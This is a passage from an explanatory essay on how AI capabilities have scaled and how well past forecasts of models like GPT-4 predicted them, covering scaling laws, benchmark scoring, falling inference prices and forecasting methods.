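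They expected schlep to bring major advances even if nobody trained a larger model than GPT-4. Agents were the obvious place to look for such advances, because Auto-GPT, the best-known agent at the time, was not very good. The later hacking experiments support this expectation, since a team of specialized agents succeeded more than twice as often as a lone agent running on the same kind of model.

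### Smaller models and falling prices

According to Erdil, two open models had overtaken the original GPT-4 on a combined index of benchmarks by December 2024. They were Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, and Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion. He puts GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion.

This is strong evidence against judging a model by its parameter count, but weaker evidence against the importance of scale. Meta trained Llama 3.3 on about 15 trillion tokens, which by the usual formula took roughly 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The model had about a twenty-sixth of GPT-4's estimated parameters, but its training used nearly a third of GPT-4's estimated compute.

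The performance of small models may also depend partly on larger ones. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, for example by training it on text that the larger one generated. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the performance of an older model called BERT while using 3% as much training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself. Erdil thinks that GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably learned from larger models in this way, which would mean that developing them still required training a large model first.

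Good models soon became widely available. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics card were at most about a year behind the leading models.

Smaller models are cheaper to run. In late 2024 OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens of output for the original GPT-4 and $10 for GPT-4o. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks in math, science and games, and found that the price of a given score fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, reaching 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, cost about 30 cents per question with a model from OpenAI's o3 series. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents per question with GPT-5.6 Luna.

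The price of reaching a given score falls fastest when the score is new, by about 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new level of ability until competitors catch up. Prices therefore reflect profit margins as well as technology, and cheaper chips also lower them. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tried to remove these effects by looking only at open models and dividing out the fall in hardware prices. According to a passage quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the remaining improvement, from better algorithms, was about threefold a year.

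Falling prices show that an ability soon requires far fewer resources than it did at first, but scale may still have been necessary to reach it initially.

### GPT-4.5: more pre-training

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 as its largest model yet and the next step in scaling up text prediction. Cotra and Piper had predicted that a model called GPT-4.5 would do much better than GPT-4 on most tests of world knowledge, practical reasoning, and solving math and science problems.

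The clearest improvement was in knowledge. On PersonQA, a set of questions about people, OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) reports 78% accuracy for GPT-4.5, compared with 28% for GPT-4o and 55% for o1, an earlier reasoning model. GPT-4.5 made up answers 19% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 52% of the time. OpenAI also described GPT-4.5's writing as better.

But OpenAI wrote that GPT-4.5 was "not a frontier model". It did worse than o1 and the smaller o3-mini on most of the company's tests for dangerous abilities, such as hacking. It solved only 2% of professional-level hacking challenges, even with 12 attempts at each. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, ran quick tests of GPT-4.5's ability to work independently and placed it between GPT-4o and o1.

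These results suggest that pre-training was no longer the best way to improve at problems that take many steps. They do not show that more pre-training had stopped working, since GPT-4.5 was ahead of GPT-4o on both PersonQA and METR's tests. GPT-4.5 is also an imperfect test of scale because OpenAI's methods had changed too. OpenAI used new post-training techniques and said the model was more than 10 times as computationally efficient as GPT-4.

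### Reasoning models: a different use of compute

Reasoning models gain from reinforcement learning, as they did in coding, and from thinking for longer before they answer. Neither requires more parameters.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that GPT-4o would have needed around 10 times as much pre-training compute to match o1 on three benchmarks of science and mathematics. Roughly half of o1's advantage seems to have come from its training in reasoning, which improves answers even with the extra thinking switched off, and half from the thinking itself. The estimate covers only subjects in which answers are easy to check, so it may not apply to writing essays or marketing emails.

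GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Yet *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts GPT-5 ahead in capability by about as much as leading models improve in a year, so total training compute cannot explain the improvement.

Reasoning training may not explain all of the recent progress either. In the same analysis, leading models began improving almost twice as fast around spring 2024, several months before reasoning models became common. This could be a false alarm, because the method also detected a speed-up in 38% of simulations that had none.

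Reinforcement learning also takes compute. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a January 2025 essay, quoted in Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 on this stage was enough for "huge gains". Amodei added that companies were already working to raise that spending to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars.

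## What was predicted in advance, and how the predictions did

If more compute explains much of the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-4, some of that improvement should have been predictable from the planned compute. OpenAI made such predictions for GPT-4's loss and its success at writing short programs. It published none for exams, hacking or most of GPT-4's other abilities. Outsiders made broader forecasts with less information, and most underestimated the improvement.

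### OpenAI's two predictions for GPT-4

A training run as large as GPT-4's is too expensive to repeat with different settings, so OpenAI developed methods that behave predictably across scales. It used the predictions to check that the methods worked.

The first prediction was of GPT-4's final loss, which OpenAI made shortly after the training run began, without using any of its partial results. OpenAI trained small models in the same way as GPT-4, with at most 1/10,000 of its compute, and fitted the scaling law L(C) = aC^b + c to their losses. By Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's compute, the largest of these models used about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, not far above the rough figure for GPT-2. OpenAI measured the losses on its own code, which was not in the training data. GPT-4's final loss fell very close to the fitted curve.

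This is an impressive result over such a large gap in compute. But OpenAI published the prediction only after it had succeeded, and gave a graph without the constants or the size of the error, so outsiders cannot check it in detail.

The second prediction was about HumanEval, the set of 164 short Python problems. This time the small models had at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute, or about 2 × 10²² FLOP, close to what the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 model used. OpenAI fitted the formula

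−E[log(pass rate)] = αC^(−k)

Here the pass rate is the share of a model's attempts that solve a given problem, E is the average over a group of problems, C is training compute, and α and k are positive constants. The left side works like a loss for whole programs. A pass rate of 1% counts as 4.6, 50% as 0.69 and 100% as 0.

Suppose the average for a group is 2 and each tenfold increase in compute cuts it by 20%. After a thousandfold increase it will be 2 × 0.8³, or about 1.02. If all the problems in the group are equally hard, their pass rate rises from 14% to 36%. (These numbers are only an illustration, since OpenAI did not publish its constants.)

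Taking the logarithm of the pass rate makes early progress visible. An improvement from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as one from 10% to 100%, although a test with one attempt per problem would hardly register the first. But measuring such low pass rates can take thousands of attempts per problem. If a model never solves a problem, its measured pass rate is zero and the logarithm is undefined.

For this reason OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems. It sorted the other 149 into six groups by how well smaller models did on them, and recorded its predictions before GPT-4's training ended. The published graph shows the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. OpenAI reports that the other predictions were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

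OpenAI does not explain this miss. It may have happened because the formula has no irreducible term, so its predicted pass rates keep approaching 100%. If vague descriptions make even a strong model fail one time in twenty, the average cannot fall below about 0.05. This limit matters most for easy problems, where the average is already small.

These predictions also aren't forecasts of GPT-4's score of 67%. A model that solves each of two problems half the time has the same average logarithm as one that solves the first a quarter of the time and the second every time, but their ordinary scores are 50% and 62.5%. The excluded problems matter too, because they are the ones where a larger model might do something no smaller model could.

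OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict and gave GPT-4's recovery on Hindsight Neglect as an example. It planned to register forecasts for more abilities before future training runs and hoped other developers would do the same.

### Why a smooth loss can hide a new ability

In 2022, a year before GPT-4's release, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic described this combination of predictable loss and unpredictable abilities in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. They argued that the predictability encourages companies to build larger models, because they can be fairly sure of getting a better one for their money. However, the companies don't know exactly which abilities the model will have, including harmful ones.

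They compare loss to climate and performance on a single task to weather. Average temperatures over a season are easier to forecast than the temperature on a particular day, because individual values vary more than averages do. Likewise, loss is an average over an enormous range of text, and any one task affects only a tiny part of it.

*The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay by the pseudonymous blogger Gwern, gives an example of how little a mistake that readers would notice at once can change a model's average loss. In the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream", a model might guess at random between "he" and "she". Its loss at that word would be one bit higher than that of a model that knows the answer. Averaged over the sentence's 73 characters, the difference is about 0.014 bits per character.

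Ganguli and colleagues give two examples of abrupt improvement besides GPT-3's three-digit addition. On MMLU, DeepMind's Gopher models with under 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, slightly above guessing, while the 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%. A family of Google models that write programs made very small gains over a hundredfold increase in size, but then the share of working programs rose from 6% to 13% between 68 and 138 billion parameters.

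The Gopher figures compare models that differ 47-fold in size, so they do not show how sudden the change was. The Google example covers only a doubling in size, so it is better evidence of a change in the trend, though 13% is still a low score.

Ganguli and colleagues also point out that people can give a language model any input, so nobody can list in advance all the tasks worth testing. A developer could therefore predict every benchmark score correctly and still not know about an ability that no benchmark covers. Players of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game that used GPT-3, found ways to make it discuss any topic they liked. In the researchers' own experiment, language models became better at recommending products or entertainment as they grew, with hardly any training data for that purpose.

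### Multiple-choice scores depend on the wrong answers too

Scores on even widely used benchmarks can be hard to predict. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces how scores on multiple-choice tests are calculated from a model's probabilities. Rylan Schaeffer had argued in 2023, with a different team, that scoring methods exaggerate sudden jumps.

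The calculation starts with the probability the model gives the right option, out of everything it could write next. The negative logarithm of this probability is the loss on the right option, which usually falls with scale. The next step divides the probability by the combined probability of all the listed options, which gives the right option's share. The model gets a mark if that share is the largest.

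The table applies this to one question with four options. The numbers are invented.

| Model | Right option | Strongest wrong option | Other two, combined | Loss on right option | Right option's share | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 3.2 | 44% | 1 |
| Medium | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 1.2 | 40% | 0 |
| Large | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.7 | 56% | 1 |

The loss on the right option falls steadily, but the score goes from 1 to 0 and back to 1. The medium model has learned that both the right option and one wrong option are plausible, and it slightly prefers the wrong one. Someone who tracked only the loss on the right option could not predict this change in score.

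Schaeffer and colleagues tested the explanation on five families of open models and 12 benchmarks. For each question, they measured the correlation between the score and training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score was the probability of the right option. When the score was that option's share of the total probability given to the listed options, only about 40% of questions had a correlation that high. Marking each answer right or wrong reduced the figure further.

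The Brier score did not restore the lost predictability, because it also depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options. Schaeffer had used it in 2023 to make jumps in BIG-Bench results disappear, but a curve can evidently be smooth and still be hard to predict.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these fluctuations need not cancel out over a whole test, because moving probability from one wrong option to another can change a mark without any opposite change elsewhere. A forecaster would have to predict the probability of each wrong option on each question. The researchers found that these probabilities tend to rise with that of the right option, but for a given probability of the right option they varied by several orders of magnitude.

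The largest models in this study had 13 billion parameters, so it is less certain how well its account applies to models of GPT-4's size. The account does help explain why OpenAI could predict performance on HumanEval. Each program a model writes either passes its tests or fails them, and the model doesn't have to pick the right program from a short list that includes wrong ones.

### Forecasts made after GPT-3

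Gwern argued in 2020 that GPT-3's results showed no sign of diminishing returns and that models with trillions of parameters would be both possible and useful. This view was unpopular at the time but held up well. By contrast, Carlini, a security researcher, admits in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025) that he had regarded language models as toys with no practical use, even after GPT-3 and PaLM.

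Gwern's numbers are less reliable. The essay puts GPT-2's loss at 3.3 and GPT-3's at 1.73, and concludes that GPT-3 roughly halved the loss. But the first figure is in bits (base-2 logarithms), while the second comes from a formula that gives loss in nats (natural logarithms). GPT-2's loss is about 2.3 nats, so the reduction was about 25%.

The essay also calculates a loss of 1.24 for a GPT-4 with a thousand times GPT-3's compute. GPT-4 used about 67 times GPT-3's compute, for which the same formula gives 1.42. Neither figure can be compared with GPT-4's actual loss, because OpenAI reported that loss only on the company's own code.

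Gwern wrote "I don't know" about which abilities would follow from a lower loss. The essay's one specific guess was that models would solve WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, by the time they reached 10 trillion parameters. GPT-4 scored 87.5% on it with perhaps 1.8 trillion parameters, though Gwern did not define what score would count as solving it.

Gwern also thought it unlikely that GPT-3 would change many organizations' research plans or start an arms race. That prediction proved wrong within two years. In a 2022 follow-up, Gwern lists DeepMind, Google and Facebook among the companies training large models, and mocks researchers who by then called the benefits of scale obvious.

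In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), Finnveden tried to quantify the abilities themselves. He took the scores of all eight GPT-3 models and sorted the benchmarks into 11 categories, such as translation and reading comprehension. He rescaled each score so that 0 meant guessing and 1 meant the best possible performance, and plotted it against the model's loss. He extended the trends with straight lines and S-shaped curves, and used Kaplan and colleagues' scaling laws to estimate how much compute a model would need to reach each loss.

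Most categories improved steadily and at similar rates. Brown and colleagues' average seemed to improve faster at the largest model sizes, partly because ten of the benchmarks tested arithmetic. Giving every category equal weight removed much of this acceleration. Finnveden suggested that arithmetic and word scrambling had improved suddenly because they were narrow tasks with a trick to learn.

He estimated that near-perfect scores would require at least a thousandfold increase in compute, and he would be somewhat surprised if a hundredfold increase were enough. GPT-4's increase of about 67-fold was a good test of this forecast, but OpenAI reported scores on only four of the benchmarks. GPT-4 reached 96.3% on ARC and 95.3% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a story, leaving little to gain on either. It was further from perfect on WinoGrande and on DROP, a reading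 test with some arithmetic, where it scored 80.9. Using Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law instead of the older one puts GPT-4's average close to the trend. The forecast did well overall, but it did not show which benchmarks would improve faster than the trend.

The blogger nostalgebraist was more doubtful, arguing in *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021) that scaling makes existing strengths more robust and easier to use but adds no fundamentally new ones. Nostalgebraist expected future models to be "highly impactful, but banal", and to remain weak at abstract reasoning.

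The essay's best argument is that a few-shot test measures both whether a model can do a task and whether it can infer the task from the prompt. Larger models are better at both, so a rising score may overstate how much they have learned. As evidence, nostalgebraist points out that GPT-3 did about as well on most of its tests as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller with extra training on each task. Small models could apparently be trained to do much of what looked new in GPT-3.

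The forecast about reasoning has held up poorly. GPT-4 solved 92% of the GSM8K word problems, and the agents of 2026 can plan and carry out attacks that take many hours. Part of that progress came from reasoning training and agent software, so it is not clear evidence against a claim about size alone. When publishing the draft, nostalgebraist noted that it contained claims the author no longer fully endorsed.

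### A forecast of GPT-4 from the month before

In February 2023, McAleese published *GPT-4 Predictions*, which turned a guess about GPT-4's training into a score on MMLU. First he estimated the compute from the number of chips OpenAI might have and how long it might run them. He then assumed that GPT-4 had 175 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens of training text, and used Hoffmann and colleagues' formula with the constants they had fitted:

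L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

With his values for the number of parameters N and tokens D, this gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.06 + 0.12 = 1.87, compared with 2.00 for GPT-3. Finally, he drew a straight line through the losses and MMLU scores of five earlier models and read off the score for a loss of 1.87.

He scored himself the next month in *Retrospective on 'GPT-4 Predictions' After the Release of GPT-4*.

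| | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Around the middle of 2023 | March 14, 2023 |
| Training compute | 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | About 2.1 × 10²⁵ according to Epoch AI |
| Parameters | 175 billion | Undisclosed; about 1.8 trillion according to Erdil |
| Input | Text only | Text and images |
| Context length | 8,192 tokens | 8,192, with a larger version of about 32,000 |
| MMLU | 79.4% | 86.4% |

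(One copy of the original post gives the MMLU forecast as 78.9%.)

McAleese calls his forecast of GPT-4's MMLU score fairly accurate because it was off by 8.1% of the true value. A commenter objected that McAleese had predicted about 20.6% wrong answers and GPT-4 gave 13.6%, so he expected about 50% more errors than it made. The commenter's measure is better for a score this close to the maximum. McAleese also expected GPT-4 to beat the previous record of 75.2% by about 4 points, and it did so by 11.

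Most of the error seems to come from the compute estimate, which was about four times too low. With Epoch AI's figure and the best split between parameters and training text, the same formula gives a loss of about 1.83. The same straight line converts that loss to an MMLU score of about 88%. This suggests that someone who knew GPT-4's compute could have predicted its average MMLU score quite well.

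Some luck would have been involved, though, because GPT-3 and Gopher have almost the same loss under this formula (2.00 and 1.99) but scored 43.9% and 60.0%. The line also reaches 100% at a loss of about 1.77, so it could not have held at much lower losses.

McAleese also predicted that readers would be unable to tell GPT-4's text from human writing. When he assessed this prediction, nobody had repeated Brown and colleagues' news experiment with GPT-4, so he could rely only on his own impression, which was that readers couldn't tell the difference.

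### Steinhardt's forecasting contests and his forecast for 2030

In 2021 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt paid forecasters to predict the best scores on several benchmarks in June of each of the next four years. The benchmarks included MMLU and MATH, a set of competition math problems. Steinhardt recalls in *AI forecasting two years in* that the first results, in 2022, were far above what the forecasters had thought likely. The best MATH score was 50.3%. One of the forecasters wrote in a comment on *AI forecasting one year in* that the forecasting contest's software had restricted how much uncertainty people could express, but that even without this limit the result would very likely have been above his 95th percentile.

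Experts Steinhardt talked to had also expected less progress. In the 2023 round, Steinhardt found that experts did fairly well. But they had seen the previous year's surprise, so it is hard to know whether they had become better forecasters or just raised their numbers.

These surprises led him to recommend what he calls first-order forecasting, which means measuring how fast a field has been improving and extending that rate, with adjustments for likely slowdowns or speedups. People tend instead to start from the current state of the art and add improvements that feel reasonable.

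In *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, Steinhardt (2023) forecast the abilities of a typical large model of 2030. He expected it to be superhuman at coding, hacking and mathematics, and to process words about five times as fast as people think, with a range of 0.5 to 20 times. He roughly guessed that it could work for several human-equivalent days before it needed a reset or outside guidance. He also expected the organization that trained it to have enough computers to run it for 1.8 million years of human-speed work.

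The forecast period has more than three years left, but parts of the forecast already look too cautious. In AISI's Zero Energy test, GPT-6 Astra worked without help for a median of 42.6 hours and broke into the network every time it finished. That result and the rewrite of Bun in 11 days suggest that hacking and coding are on or ahead of schedule, although neither included a direct comparison with human experts. Scores below 50% on FrontierCode show that coding models still fall short of what project maintainers want.

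Steinhardt cited the forecasting site Metaculus, where the median forecast for an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2028. A Google DeepMind model reached a gold-medal score in July 2025.

### Fine-tuning small models to reveal a coming ability

Scores near chance are the hardest case for any of these methods because they show no trend to extend. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found a way to get some information from models that score near chance. Like nostalgebraist, they started from the observation that extra training on a task can bring out an ability that prompting does not.

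When they fine-tuned small models on a task, the models began to beat guessing at a higher loss, that is, at an earlier stage of development. The more examples they used, the earlier this happened. The researchers describe a model's score with

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's loss in ordinary text prediction, B is the score from guessing, E is the loss at which the ability appears, and A is how fast the score rises after that. The threshold E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples D:

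E(D) = k × log(D)^α + C

Here k, α and C are constants to fit. The method is to fine-tune several weak models on different amounts of data, fit these formulas, and extend the curve down to the handful of examples in a normal prompt. The extended curve predicts how low the loss must be before an ordinary model can do the task.

To test it, Snell and colleagues used versions of the open model OpenLLaMA saved at different points in training. They made predictions from the 3-billion-parameter model, which scored near chance with ordinary prompts, and checked them against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The predictions for all four benchmarks were within 0.1 nats of the true threshold, which was their criterion for success. They then removed the most advanced versions of the small model to see how far ahead they could predict.

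| Benchmark | What it tests | Furthest successful prediction, in compute |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam knowledge | 4.3 times ahead |
| GSM8K | Math word problems | 3.9 times ahead |
| CoLA | Whether sentences are grammatical | 2.3 times ahead |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 1.9 times ahead |

The margin of 0.1 nats is generous. Kaplan and colleagues found that tenfold more compute reduces loss by about 11%. At that rate, an error of 0.1 nats at a loss of 2 corresponds to nearly a threefold error in compute. A method that predicts only two to four times ahead needs to be more precise than that to be useful. Many of the actual errors with the full data were much smaller than 0.1 nats, but on GSM8K one prediction failed even though an earlier one had succeeded.

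Snell and colleagues acknowledge that predicting across a fourfold increase in compute is far short of the thousandfold increase OpenAI covered on HumanEval. The comparison is somewhat unfair to them, because OpenAI included only problems that its small models could solve at least occasionally. Still, compute grew about 67-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so a fourfold range would not have been enough to predict GPT-4's abilities from GPT-3.

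Meta's Llama 2 models, with up to 70 billion parameters, solved almost nothing in APPS, the collection of harder programming problems. The researchers also predicted that a Llama 2 model would start to succeed on these problems at around 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. Testing this would require training a model that large on the same data.

Choosing training text may be a more practical use of the method. It correctly predicted that the second version of OpenLLaMA, which differed from the first only in its data, would start to improve on MMLU sooner. A developer could use it to compare two collections of text without training a large model on each.

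Snell and colleagues do not know why fine-tuning moves the threshold. They also warn that the method may work less well for tasks that require an agent to combine many skills. That is a serious limitation for predicting dangerous abilities, since breaking into a network is such a task.

### Trends across model families and over time

Observational scaling laws, which Ruan and colleagues proposed in 2024, need no new training because they use the published scores of many companies' models. According to Snell and colleagues, they improve predictions by using the correlations between model families. A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others, so a few underlying numbers can summarize most of its results. Within a family, each of these numbers rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, as the capability score does in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. This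 relationship differs between families because some developers use compute more efficiently than others. A second curve relates these numbers to the score on the task being predicted.

This approach lets a forecaster use dozens of models instead of the four or five in a typical family. But the models differ in many ways besides compute, including whether their training data contained the test questions. The forecaster also has less information to use when every existing model scores near zero.

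In 2025 and 2026, many forecasters extended trends over time instead of over compute, partly because companies no longer disclosed how much compute they used. Such trends can be unstable. AISI, for example, shortened its estimated doubling time for hacking by about 40% within three months.

Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews forecasts its author made that January for the rest of the year. By early March, a numerical forecast of the length of software tasks that AI could complete half the time already looked too low. The post also scores ten qualitative forecasts, including one that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal. After AI proved dozens of specialized theorems in a short period, the author at first thought that forecast was wrong too, but after a closer look found the case more ambiguous.
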